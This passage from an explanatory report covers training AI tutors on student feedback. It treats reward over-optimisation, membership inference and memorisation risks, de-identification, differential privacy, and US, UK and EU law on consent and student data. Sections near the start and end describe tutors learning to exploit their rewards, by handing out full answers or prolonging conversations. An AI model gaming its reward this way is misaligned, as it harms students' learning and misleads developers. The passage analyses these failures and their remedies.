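If the developer uses the latest version as the reference model for each new round, the formula applies again to probabilities that have already shifted. Two rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same effect as one with 0.05. In the worked example, a second round raises the share of full answers from 56% to 87% and lowers later success from 0.42 to 0.37. Using a larger $\beta$ in each round offers little protection, since three rounds at 0.3 have the same effect as one at 0.1. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, a second round with the same reward changes nothing.

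Students can change even if the reference stays fixed. If a tutor usually gives the answer when someone asks twice, students may stop thinking about its hints. Suppose this lowers the success rate after a hint from 0.55 to 0.40. The full answer's lead over the hint then grows to 0.55, and the factor in its favour rises from 55 to about 245. The new records would look like evidence that hints don't work, although the previous tutor had taught students to ignore them.

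*TeachLM* provides evidence that students adapt to their tutor. Polygence's students spoke 29.9% of the words in sessions with human tutors, while people who used the company's earlier GPT-4 tutor contributed only 10.5%. The two groups were different people, and the human sessions took place on video calls, so the tutor may not account for the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a developer who trained a simulated student on the GPT-4 sessions would get a quiet student, and a tutor that practised on it would learn to do most of the talking.

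The tutor's old habits also become harder to re-examine, because it produces fewer of the alternatives. In the worked example, 10,000 replies contain 6,000 hints before training and about 600 afterwards. The Dutch router avoided this by choosing a prompt at random a fifth of the time. A developer can do the same with the kinds of reply that teachers consider acceptable, so that every round includes new evidence about each kind.

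### Which remedies help

**Combining several rewards** reduces how much a tutor can gain from a single shortcut. For example, a clinical tutor that reveals the diagnosis scores higher on the outcome but lower on the quality of its questions. The developer has to put the scores on similar scales before adding them, or the one that varies most will dominate the total. Chang and colleagues did this for PEARL, their mathematics tutor. They also added a penalty for long conversations, which, like any penalty for time, could hurt students who need longer.

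Extra rewards don't help if they all miss the same fault. The question "What is 1/4 times 1/2?" tells the student which operation to use, but it would pass most of the checks described so far because it is accurate, friendly, easy to answer and not a full solution. A score for whether the student still has to choose the operation would catch it.

A **hard veto** suits errors that good teaching can't make up for, such as dangerous medical advice. It works less well for faults that are a matter of degree. The stricter variant that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried leaked about as little as their best penalized tutor, but its students improved by only 12.6 points instead of 21.2. They improved by 20.5 points when the tutor could plan its reply in hidden text first. A veto also covers only what the developer thought to forbid, which is why a ban on full answers left the worked example at 0.51.

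**A stronger penalty** for moving away from the starting model limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a later success of 0.50, and raising it to 1 gives 0.53. No value of $\beta$ raises it above the 0.55 the tutor had before training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It worked like **early stopping**, which means ending training before the model over-optimizes the reward. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

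Early stopping takes no extra work, but the developer needs to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score began to fall. The reward used in training keeps rising past that point, so a tutoring company has to track another measure. The best candidate is what students can do later without help.

**Randomized checks** are more useful than the other remedies, which all depend on someone having guessed what might go wrong. The developer randomly assigns students to the new tutor or the old one, then compares how they do on a problem that they solve without help and that isn't used in training. In the worked example, about 250 students per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.55 to 0.42. With the partial fix, the fall is only to 0.51, and detecting it would take about 3,700 students per group, so a developer with one school's students would probably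 miss it.

Comparing each version only with the previous one has a similar weakness, because several small losses in a row could each go unnoticed. Keeping a small random group of students on the original tutor lets the developer measure the total loss. The developer should also change the test problems from time to time so that they don't become a target too.

Randomization can improve the reward as well as check it. If the tutor in the example chose randomly between a hint, a sub-question and a full answer for a few weeks, the developer would find success rates on the later test of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35 respectively. Using those rates as the reward, again with $\beta = 0.1$, would produce a tutor that gives hints 84% of the time and raises later success to 0.58. This method needs far fewer students than scoring every reply separately, because the developer estimates only three averages.

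Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

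## How a tuned model can expose student data

To compare tutors by their students' scores on a later test, a developer has to keep each conversation linked to the student until the scores arrive. Training creates more copies of the conversations, and some of their content can end up in the model's weights, where deleting the saved conversations won't remove it.

### What a tutoring record contains

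Suppose Lena, stuck on the problem about Jo and Mo, had typed "can we go slow im dyslexic and my dad moved out sunday". Her record would reveal a disability, a family crisis and some distress, as well as a mistake with fractions. Removing her name would leave all of that, along with her spelling, her missing capitals and months of wrong answers.

Real tutoring sessions contain plenty of personal information. In the Polygence sessions behind *TeachLM*, rapport and personal guidance took up to 25% of the first meeting. About a fifth of the talk in that category was encouragement and emotional support, and another sixth was college and career advice. One of the study's measures of a good tutor is how much it learns about a student's background and goals, so a tutor that scores higher on it also collects more personal information.

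### One record from storage to release

| Stage | What holds Lena's words | How they can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Logs and backups | A stolen password or a careless employee |
| Labelling | The transcript that a teacher, contractor or outside model reads | The reader recognizes her, or another company keeps a copy |
| Training set | The cleaned conversation, with its rating or preferred reply | Someone shares the file with a name still in it |
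| Reward model | Weights trained on the conversation and its label | Someone with the weights tests whether her record was used |
| Released model | Weights of the tutor itself | A user's prompt brings out a passage or a name |

Labelling can expose student data in a way that is easy to overlook, because the labeller is often another company's model. Scarlatos and colleagues tuned a small open model partly because using large proprietary ones means giving up control of private student data. But they used GPT-4o to score the training replies, so a school that copied the method with real students would send those students' conversations to OpenAI.

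Encryption and access rules can protect the files, but they don't stop a released model from reproducing something it learned from them.

### Memorization and membership inference

A model has memorized a passage if, given the beginning, it can produce the rest almost word for word, and could not have done so without training on that passage. The second condition excludes text that is easy to guess. For example, any model can complete "half of a quarter is" without having seen Lena's conversation.

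Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. It works because training changes how a model responds to the records it was trained on, usually by making their wording more probable. The person running the test normally has the text already and learns only that the developer trained on it, but even that can be harmful. If a company tuned its model only on pupils in a dyslexia programme, confirming that a pupil's conversation was included would reveal her diagnosis. A parent could also use such a test to check a school's promise not to train on their child's work.

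Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how well a test could tell whether a passage was in the training data of models tuned on news articles. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the passages that were not. It detected 99.0% of the training passages when they had updated all 7 billion weights of Llama-2, but only 17.6% when they had used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For the much smaller GPT-2, it detected 82.6% when they had updated all the weights and 1.5% when they had used LoRA.

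Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, many of the test's flags can be wrong when few of the candidates were in the training data. If someone tests 10,000 conversations and the developer trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag another 99 with the fully tuned Llama-2. With LoRA, it would flag about 18 correctly and 99 wrongly, so most flags would be wrong.

Scarlatos and colleagues used LoRA, which counts in their method's favour, but training fewer weights doesn't always reduce memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a comparison in which training only a model's "head", its final part, carried the highest risk of memorization, probably because of overfitting.

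The test that Ilić and colleagues used needs the probabilities the model assigns to words. A developer can hide these, but that may not be enough to protect the training data. *Leaky Students* (2026), which studies models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own replies, found traces of the training records even when the tester could see only text.

### Does preference training leak less?

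How a tuned model can expose student data depends on whether there is a separate reward model. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave models the same invented programs in different ways and counted how many each model memorized. Some programs contained made-up file paths with people's names, as a stand-in for personal data.

| How the programs entered training | Whole examples memorized | Personal file paths reproduced |
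|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training, 2 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training, 7 billion weights | 19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes on only a score for each reply, which carries little of the original text. Direct preference training updates the model using the text itself, and models trained this way memorized whole examples about as often as models given supervised fine-tuning. They reproduced very few of the file paths, though, so the risk depends on the kind of content. Pappu and colleagues used a close relative of DPO as the direct method and tested it on different models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) also concludes that DPO leaves preference data more open to membership inference than reinforcement learning does,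 because DPO tends to overfit.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove everything a model memorized in earlier training. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the programs, then applied reinforcement learning without them, and the model retained between 43% and 47% of the examples it had memorized. Training for many tutors, including those of Scarlatos and of Woodrow, also begins with supervised fine-tuning.

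A tuned model can also reveal which prompts were used in its reinforcement learning. It rarely repeats them, and Pappu and colleagues found fewer than 1% memorized. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, could often tell which problems a model had practised on by comparing its behaviour before and after training. Given one problem from training and one from outside it, their method picked the training problem about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked less well on problems the model could already solve. The method needs the model's weights, so a tutor that students can only chat with is less exposed.

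In most tutor training, Lena's words are the input and the model learns to produce the teacher's reply, but this doesn't fully protect her privacy. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small models on German hospital summaries to write follow-up plans, with patients' names appearing only in the input. When given text from the summaries to complete, the tuned models produced the correct name 46 times on average, compared with 25 times for a model not trained on the summaries. Both kinds of model produced only about 15 different names, so common names and repetition account for much of the count.

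Tuning can also expose personal data from a model's original training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) found that reinforcement learning on harmless facts made models more likely to reveal email addresses they had already memorized. The effect was largest in the biggest of the three models.

A simulated student carries a higher risk than a tutor because it learns to produce the student's own words. *TeachLM* put a project number in each training prompt so that its developers could later make the model behave like a particular student. When staff asked the resulting models about their academic background and interests, the models answered in a style similar to the real students'. The prompts also contained a list of facts about each student, so the answers didn't come from the weights alone. A developer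 can use such a model internally, but should be much more careful about releasing it than the tutor.

### De-identifying a transcript

De-identification starts with a program that marks possible identifiers, such as names, schools, ages and email addresses. A second check decides whether each one refers to a person in the conversation. The software then replaces the true identifiers with a label or an invented equivalent, such as "Marta" for "Lena". Finally, a person reviews a sample. With invented names, a real name that the software missed doesn't stand out.

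Mathematics makes the first two steps unusually hard. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, checked 1,000 sessions that a tutoring platform had redacted with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft program. Presidio had labelled the decimals in the answer to a division problem as a driver's licence number. Of the messages it had altered, 65% contained no personal information that needed removing. It had also missed 159 names, often for trivial reasons. For example, it tends to catch "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", which is a serious weakness because students rarely use capitals.

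Names in word problems cause a different confusion, because a redaction tool should keep the name of a fictional Jo but remove that of a classmate called Jo. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a two-step system they built to run entirely on a school's own computer. Small models mark anything that might be an identifier, then a larger one reads the surrounding conversation and decides whether to redact it. They tested the system on short homework chats and long lessons, then on conversations in which real students' names appeared alongside names from word problems.

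| Method and test | Identifiers missed | Redactions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (Zhou and colleagues) | 22–25% | 75–77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which messages were mathematical (Zhou and colleagues) | 24% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: short chats, long lessons (Zhang and colleagues) | 23%, 61% | 4%, 2% |
| Local two-step system: short chats, long lessons | 2%, 2% | 7%, 5% |
| The same system with confusable names: short chats, long lessons | 11%, 6% | 10%, 1% |

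A 2% miss rate still leaves many identifiers in thousands of conversations. The 100 long lessons contained 1,445 turns with an identifier. If each of those turns had one, the best system would miss about one identifier every three lessons. Processing 100,000 conversations would take about 13 days on the laptop that Zhang and colleagues used.

Even perfect redaction would leave quasi-identifiers, details that identify someone only in combination. Suppose Lena's year has 150 pupils, 15 of them dyslexic. If she is the only one of the 15 whose parent moved out that month, her classmates could recognize her from the sentence she typed. Her writing style could also link the conversation to an essay with her name on it. At Polygence, a project's subject alone may identify a student, since over 80% of completed projects end in something the student can show publicly. A transcript about a cardboard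 wind tunnel may point to the one student who built it, and removing every mention of the wind tunnel would leave little for a model to learn from.

### Differential privacy

De-identification tries to find the dangerous words. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the model, whatever the record contains. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ by one record. A training method $M$, which includes some randomness, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible models $O$,

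$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely a single record can make any outcome, and $\delta$ allows a small amount beyond that limit. If both were zero, the record would have no effect.

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits the share of training records that a membership inference test can detect. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon = 1$, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 2.7% of them. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice in research, the limit is 99.97%, which is above the 99.0% that Ilić and colleagues achieved with no protection. The guarantee at 8 is therefore very weak, but training with that budget can still reduce leakage because real tests usually do much worse than the limit.

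Private training changes the ordinary update in four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of records, so that Lena's record is absent from most updates.
2. Compute each record's gradient, the change to the weights that the record calls for, and clip it to a maximum length. If the limit is 1 and Lena's gradient has length 4, divide it by 4. Leave a gradient of length 0.3 alone.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise scaled to the limit, and update the weights with the result.
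4. Calculate how much of the budget all the updates so far have used, and stop before exceeding it.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a small model kept 85–90% of the improvement that ordinary training gave on two mathematics tests, but only 45% on common-sense questions, where there was more to gain. Training the model privately to imitate worked solutions brought no detectable improvement on the mathematics tests at the same $\varepsilon$, which is discouraging for developers who want a tutor to copy good teachers.

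Private training may work less well with small datasets. In the hospital study by Szep and colleagues, it kept about 92% of the usual gain with 26,306 discharge summaries and about 46% with 2,553 pathology reports. The tasks differed, so size may not be the only reason, but a single school's records would be closer in size to the pathology dataset.

Noise and clipping also put small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the noise in an update typically has size 20 and the clipping limit is 1. If 400 students need the same change to the tutor, their gradients can add up to 400, far above the noise. Eight students who use a screen reader can add at most 8. Their gradients may also be the longest, because the tutor serves them worst, so clipping shortens them the most. The tutor's average score could stay high even if it learned almost nothing about these students.

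### Protecting a student or a message

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If that is a single reply, the 300 replies Lena receives before her test are 300 separate records. A budget of $\varepsilon$ per reply gives all $k$ of her replies together a weaker guarantee, with budget $k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ per reply, her total budget is 2,400, which guarantees nothing. Even at 0.01 per reply, her total is 3. The allowance $\delta$ also grows, to $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$, which in this case is about 6,000 times larger. A $\delta$ of 0.00001 would become about 0.06.

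The developer can instead combine everything from Lena into one gradient and clip that, which protects her data as a whole. A dataset of 300,000 replies from 1,000 students then has only 1,000 records, so the same amount of noise hides much more of what the students have in common. This method also doesn't protect what a friend says about Lena in the friend's own conversations, because that belongs to the friend's record.

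If only the ratings are sensitive, training the reward model privately is enough, because anything a developer later computes from it has the same protection. But reinforcement learning for a tutor usually also uses students' messages as prompts, and these would need separate protection.

Less demanding measures help but don't guarantee privacy. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added invented preference pairs in which the better reply kept a secret and the worse one revealed it. A membership test ranked a preference pair used in training above an unused one 80% of the time without these additions and about 60% of the time with them. The reduction did not hold for every kind of pair.

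### Other ways to limit exposure

Running a small model on the school's own computers keeps student conversations away from outside companies. But the model can still memorize those conversations and repeat them to its users, who will include Lena's classmates, the people most likely to recognize her.

Federated training lets several schools train a shared model without pooling their records. Each school trains the current model on its own data and sends back only the change in weights, and a central server averages the changes. This removes the single large database that a thief would want. But a school's weight changes can reveal something about its records, and the averaged model can memorize as much as one trained in the usual way. Developers who want a privacy guarantee for the finished model therefore need to combine federated training with differential privacy.

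Synthetic dialogues protect student data if the generator was trained with a privacy-preserving method. The developer can then sample as many conversations as needed and train on them normally, without further privacy loss. Without such a method, the generator may repeat real students' words in the synthetic dialogues. Either way, the dialogues don't include later test scores.

Some developers need only a few averages, not transcripts. For example, they can reward each kind of reply by its later success rate. But even averages can expose a student in a small class. If 24 pupils have a success rate of 50% and the rate becomes 52% when Lena joins, she must have solved her problem, because the number of successes rose from 12 to 13. Reporting only on large groups, or adding a little noise to the averages, prevents this.

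Keeping student data only briefly limits how much a thief can steal at once. This partly conflicts with using delayed tests, but the developer can delete Lena's words after a few days and keep only a record of the kind of reply she received until her score arrives.

### Why deletion doesn't reach the weights

Deleting a student's record after training doesn't change the model. Each update combines gradients from many students, and later updates build on the resulting weights, so there is no separate set of weights to delete for one student. The record can also affect later training data. If it made the tutor slightly more likely to ask a certain question, other students' answers to that question go into the next training set.

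The reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the record was used and retrain without that record. This is practical for a small tutor, since one round of Woodrow's training took about seven hours. It would be too expensive for a large company to do for every family that exercises a legal right to deletion. Keeping separate LoRA weights for each school or term would reduce the work, because the developer would have to retrain only one set.

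Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text. Szep and colleagues tested a method that lowers the probability of chosen names. On their smallest model, correct completions of names fell from 46 to 29, close to the 25 that the untuned model guessed. On a model with 8 billion weights, correct completions rose from 48 to 51, while the score for the medical task dropped from 0.74 to 0.64. Training the larger model to prefer text with the names masked worked much better. It left only 3 correct completions and a task score of 0.70.

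In this test, the researchers used different names from the ones they had targeted for unlearning. The results therefore show how far unlearning spreads to similar information, but not whether it would satisfy a request to remove one student's data. Testing only right after unlearning may not be enough, because Zhang and Mireshghallah found that unrelated training can cause a model to reveal information it had seldom revealed before. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore repeat the test after every later update.

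## Consent and the law on training with student data

A developer can't easily remove a student's words from a trained model, so the best time to get permission is before training. If the student is 12, the parents are usually the people to ask, but in practice the school often agrees on their behalf.

### What valid consent needs

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which revised US privacy rules for children, requires a parent's consent before an online service shares a child's data for a purpose the service doesn't depend on. That consent must be freely given, informed, specific and unambiguous. European law uses the same four terms, and all four conditions are hard to meet in schools.

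Consent is freely given only if a family can refuse without losing anything. When a teacher sets homework in the tutor, a student who refuses to use it misses the homework. A family that refuses only training need not lose anything, because the tutor can answer the student whether or not the developer later trains on the conversation. The developer should therefore ask for consent to use the tutor and consent to training separately. Even then, some parents will hesitate to say no to the school that grades their child.

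When it asks for consent, the developer may also not know all the ways it will use the data. In September it might plan to train a reward model on ratings, and by March it might want to build a simulated student, which carries a higher privacy risk. The phrase "to improve our services" covers both uses without telling parents what they are. Naming the uses planned now and asking again when they change is more honest.

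In a Q&A republished by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC, 2025), a campaigner argues that the user agreement parents sign when a school hands out laptops is not consent to everything education companies do with student data.

Chang and colleagues write that they obtained explicit consent for research use in the Dutch trial of an adaptive tutor "through agreements with the participating educational platform". They followed European data protection law and limited access to the research team. They don't report whether anyone asked the 359 students or their parents about the trial, or whether a student could refuse to take part and keep using the tutor. The tutoring company employed one of the researchers, so it had an interest in the result.

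A platform can collect consent from its users and pass on the records, but it can't consent for them. In the Netherlands, when an online service relies on consent, a parent must consent for anyone under 16, which includes many high-school students. The trial also randomly assigned students to a version of the tutor and trained the router on their conversations, and a student could reasonably accept one of these and refuse the other.

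### What US schools may share

The main US law on school records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It applies to schools that receive money from the federal Department of Education and bars them from releasing education records without a parent's written consent, with many exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that an education record must contain information directly related to a student and be maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A conversation that a tutoring company stores for Lena's school would probably meet both conditions. The student takes over the parents' rights at 18 or on entering college.

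Schools rarely ask parents before sharing records with a software company, because they can treat the company as a "school official". Four conditions apply:

- The school decides that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
- The school directly controls how the company keeps and uses the records.
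- The company follows FERPA's limits on using the records and passing them on.

A contract can establish the direct control, and sometimes the company's ordinary terms of service are enough. The company may then use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for. According to the Congressional Research Service, this generally rules out selling them or reusing them for another purpose.

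How this limit applies to training depends on what the developer trains. Using Lena's answer of 3/4 to choose her next hint is plainly part of tutoring her. Using a year of her conversations to build a general chatbot for other customers looks like a new purpose. Tuning the same tutor for the same school falls between the two, so the contract's wording matters a great deal.

FERPA restricts behavioural signals the least. A company may disclose de-identified records without consent, including data on how long students take over a task. Records count as de-identified if no one could reasonably identify a student from them, alone or combined with other releases and available information. A table of right and wrong answers can meet this standard much more easily than a transcript. Later test scores are harder to use, because someone has to match them to a student's conversations before removing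 the student's identity. A separate FERPA exception allows certain studies done on a school's behalf to improve instruction, which could include a school's own comparison of two tutors.

Teachers' edits can create legal problems when a teacher uses a tool that the district hasn't approved. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in summer 2026, it promised not to train on teachers' inputs or the tool's outputs. Anthropic clarified in August that even with that promise, teachers who uploaded student work without further approval from their district might still violate FERPA (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, *Education Week*).

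Parents can't sue a school under FERPA. The Department of Education investigates complaints and can withhold federal money, a penalty that falls on the school rather than the company. Tech Policy Press' *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA* argues that vendors therefore escape responsibility, and reports that fewer than 25% of school contracts specify the purpose of sharing data. It is hard to show that a company went beyond the agreed purpose when the contract doesn't state one.

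There are several efforts to close this gap. Clarke (2026) proposes that Congress bar companies that act as school officials from training commercial AI on student data, and that the FTC enforce the ban. The *LIFE with AI Act*, a Senate HELP Committee bill, would let parents see parts of a school's technology contracts before the school signs them. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), the department planned to start revising its FERPA regulations in September 2026, including the rules on sharing records with vendors.

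### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to companies. An online service for children under 13 needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. The FTC gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of its revised COPPA rule.

In its explanation of the rule, the agency wrote that disclosing a child's data to a third party to train or develop AI is "not integral" to a service. A company therefore needs separate consent for that disclosure and can't deny the service to a child whose parents refuse. A supplier that only helps to run the service is not a third party under the rule, so a tutoring company could pay another firm to label Lena's conversations without asking her parents again. The company would need the separate consent if the supplier used the conversations to train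 its own models. A tutoring company that trains its own tutor on the conversations isn't disclosing them, but it still needs valid consent for that use.

The revised rule also bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. They have to set a deadline for deletion and explain why they need the data until then, so a developer that is waiting for later test scores should put the test date in its policy. The definition of personal information now includes voiceprints, which matters for tutors that students talk to.

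Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) notes that the FTC did not explain whether the consent requirement covers data companies had already collected, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training.

The FTC has not settled how much tuning on student data a school can authorize. Its existing guidance lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education. A 2024 proposal would have written this into the COPPA rule and allowed companies to use the data to improve the particular service the school had authorized. The agency postponed that part of the proposal to avoid a conflict with the coming FERPA changes.

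About 600,000 children under 13 used the classroom platform Edmodo in 2020, and the company used their data to show advertisements. Its terms made teachers and schools "solely responsible" for obtaining parents' consent, in a paragraph that a teacher had to scroll to find. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that this was unfair and said that legal responsibility stays with the company.

The settlement required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had built with information from children without authorization from their school or consent from their parents. For a tutor that the developer has retrained many times, this could cost far more than a fine, because it might mean starting again from the original model. Edmodo also had to delete children's data within a year, which would leave time for Lena's test after three weeks but not for an exam two years later. (The government suspended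 the $6 million penalty because Edmodo couldn't pay.)

### State laws on improving products

State laws can differ on whether a company may use identifiable student data to improve its products. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bans selling students' information and using it for targeted advertising, but expressly leaves companies free to use it to develop and improve their own services. New York forbids commercial use of students' personal information, and its regulations under Education Law 2-d count using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students" as a commercial purpose. A company could therefore argue that it may tune its tutor on identifiable conversations in California, but it couldn't make that argument in New York. De-identified records are easier to use in both states.

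### European and British rules

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in a slightly different form, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is only one option. A state school usually relies on its public task of educating children, and a company that runs a tutor on the school's instructions can work under that basis. If the company trains a model for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own basis. It will often claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the student's interests, giving particular weight to those of children.

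Under the GDPR, data that a school collected to teach Lena also can't be used for an incompatible purpose. Whether training is compatible depends on factors such as how closely it relates to her lessons, what her family would expect, and how sensitive the data is. Researchers have more freedom to reuse data for scientific research if they use safeguards. The Dutch researchers may therefore have had firmer legal grounds for their study than a company would have for routine daily training.

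Training on transcripts is harder to justify than training on ratings or answers. Lena's message about her dyslexia contains health information, which the GDPR allows organizations to use only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. Students can disclose such information in any lesson, even one on fractions, so a developer who wants to train on whole conversations has to plan for it.

Where an online service relies on consent to use personal data, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from age 16, though countries may lower the age to 13, as Britain has. Britain's Children's Code covers many online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under the code, companies should put the child's best interests first and not nudge children into giving up more data than they need to. A company would find it hard to defend a tutor that keeps asking a tired 12-year-old to rate its replies.

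Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. A developer therefore can't reward a tutor when a student's voice sounds happier. Nam and colleagues' tutor would probably fall outside the ban because it used the text of a conversation to judge whether the student sounded positive.

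The Act also classes any AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer what a student learns next. A knowledge-tracing system that grades students and picks their exercises could easily qualify, while a chatbot that only explains homework might not. Among other duties, developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Developers need to check whether the delay covers their product before relying on either date.

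In England, the Department for Education publishes safety standards for AI products in schools. Under these standards, which are guidance rather than a separate law, a company should confirm that it has a lawful basis before using pupils' personal data for commercial purposes such as training or fine-tuning models. Pupils also normally own the copyright in their written work, so a company that wants to train on a pupil's essay needs permission to use the writing as well as a lawful basis for using the personal data. The January 2026 version added sections on pupils' cognitive development and on manipulation, which are relevant to any reward based on keeping students in the conversation.

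### The Microsoft agreement

A contract can be stricter than the law. In September 2026, Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), which it had negotiated with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that runs the academy. The contract bars Microsoft from using data from students or teachers to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model.

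The ban covers prompts, replies, uploaded files, interaction logs and what the contract calls behavioural signals, so it applies to almost every signal in this field, including ratings, next answers and teachers' edits. "Training" includes any use of data to change how a model behaves, so choosing better prompts, as the Dutch router did, would probably count even though the model's weights stay the same. Microsoft can't avoid the ban by removing names or by generating synthetic conversations from real ones. The ban also applies to data the company collected earlier, and it continues after the agreement ends.

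The ban on benchmarking means Microsoft can't use the data to check whether a new version of its tutor teaches better than the old one, even if it never trains on the results. A school could presumably still compare the versions itself, since the ban applies only to the provider.

There are several exceptions:

- Microsoft may use the data to improve specific safety tools, such as one that detects signs of self-harm.
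- It may use de-identified technical data, called telemetry, to fix faults and improve its products, though not to train generative models or profile students.
- The agreement excludes general-purpose products that schools happen to use, such as ordinary office software.

Sparks questions the second exception because several de-identified records can together identify a student. Her example combines clues from a student's essay and a teacher's request for help with a letter. Those texts would count as protected data under the agreement, so telemetry should reveal less. What "improve" allows is harder to determine. If usage counts show that students often close the window after a guiding question, a product team might rewrite the tutor's instructions to ask fewer of them. The contract doesn't make clear whether that counts as training, and the change would have the same flaw as a reward for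 keeping students in the chat. Microsoft's *Privacy and Responsible AI in the Study and Learn Agent* describes this kind of collection for one study tool, which may record how often students use its features but not what they write.

Another clause bars features designed to keep students engaged "for longer than the learning task requires". A tutor rewarded for longer conversations could learn to prolong them without anyone designing it to, so a strict reading of the clause would rule out conversation length as a reward.

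Accounts differ on when the protections start. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, said they would apply from November 1 to all schools with Microsoft contracts. The contract itself refers to customers who have opted in and gives Microsoft 90 days, until early December, to make the terms available on request. Fortune (2026) reports that the standard becomes enforceable once it is written into a district's agreement. A district that wants to rely on the protections should have the terms in its own contract. The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, though the training ban would remain in force.

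OpenAI and Anthropic said in September that they were discussing similar terms with the union, while Google had not said whether it would offer them. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the Associated Press that the protections were meaningful but needed every large company to sign. He also worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use a product, which is a separate question from whether it helps anyone learn. In December, Weingarten and Smith (2026), in *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, argued that developing AI and protecting students are compatible, but that time to do both is running out. (Randi Weingarten is the AFT's president.)

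### Education accounts, consumer accounts and the rating button

Other providers' promises depend on the kind of account. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Google could train on conversations in ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini accounts unless the user changed a setting, but their education versions excluded conversations from training by default. Anthropic asked consumers to choose whether to allow training and excluded education and business customers by default. If Lena's school has an education contract but she does her homework in a free account, the school's terms don't cover those conversations.

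Submitted ratings can be an exception. OpenAI's consumer policy allowed it to train on the whole conversation attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic's terms also allowed training on feedback that users chose to submit, including feedback from commercial customers. Lena might think she was approving one hint, but her click could allow training on everything she had typed in the conversation, including the message about her father. Schools should ask what data a rating sends and switch off the button if they object to sharing it.

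Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, runs on other companies' models, so a district needs promises about how both Khan Academy and its suppliers will use students' conversations. Khan Academy has said that its suppliers may not train on them. That ban doesn't stop Khan Academy from using the conversations to improve Khanmigo, so the district also has to find out how Khan Academy itself uses them.

All these terms can change. A clause in the district's own contract is better protection than a help page.

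### Testing on pupils without asking

The preamble to the Microsoft agreement rejects the idea of schools as "a source for data collection or experiments". Pupils have to be in school, they can't easily judge the risks, and a company may profit from what it learns. Parents who discover an undisclosed trial may also stop trusting the teacher who used the tool.

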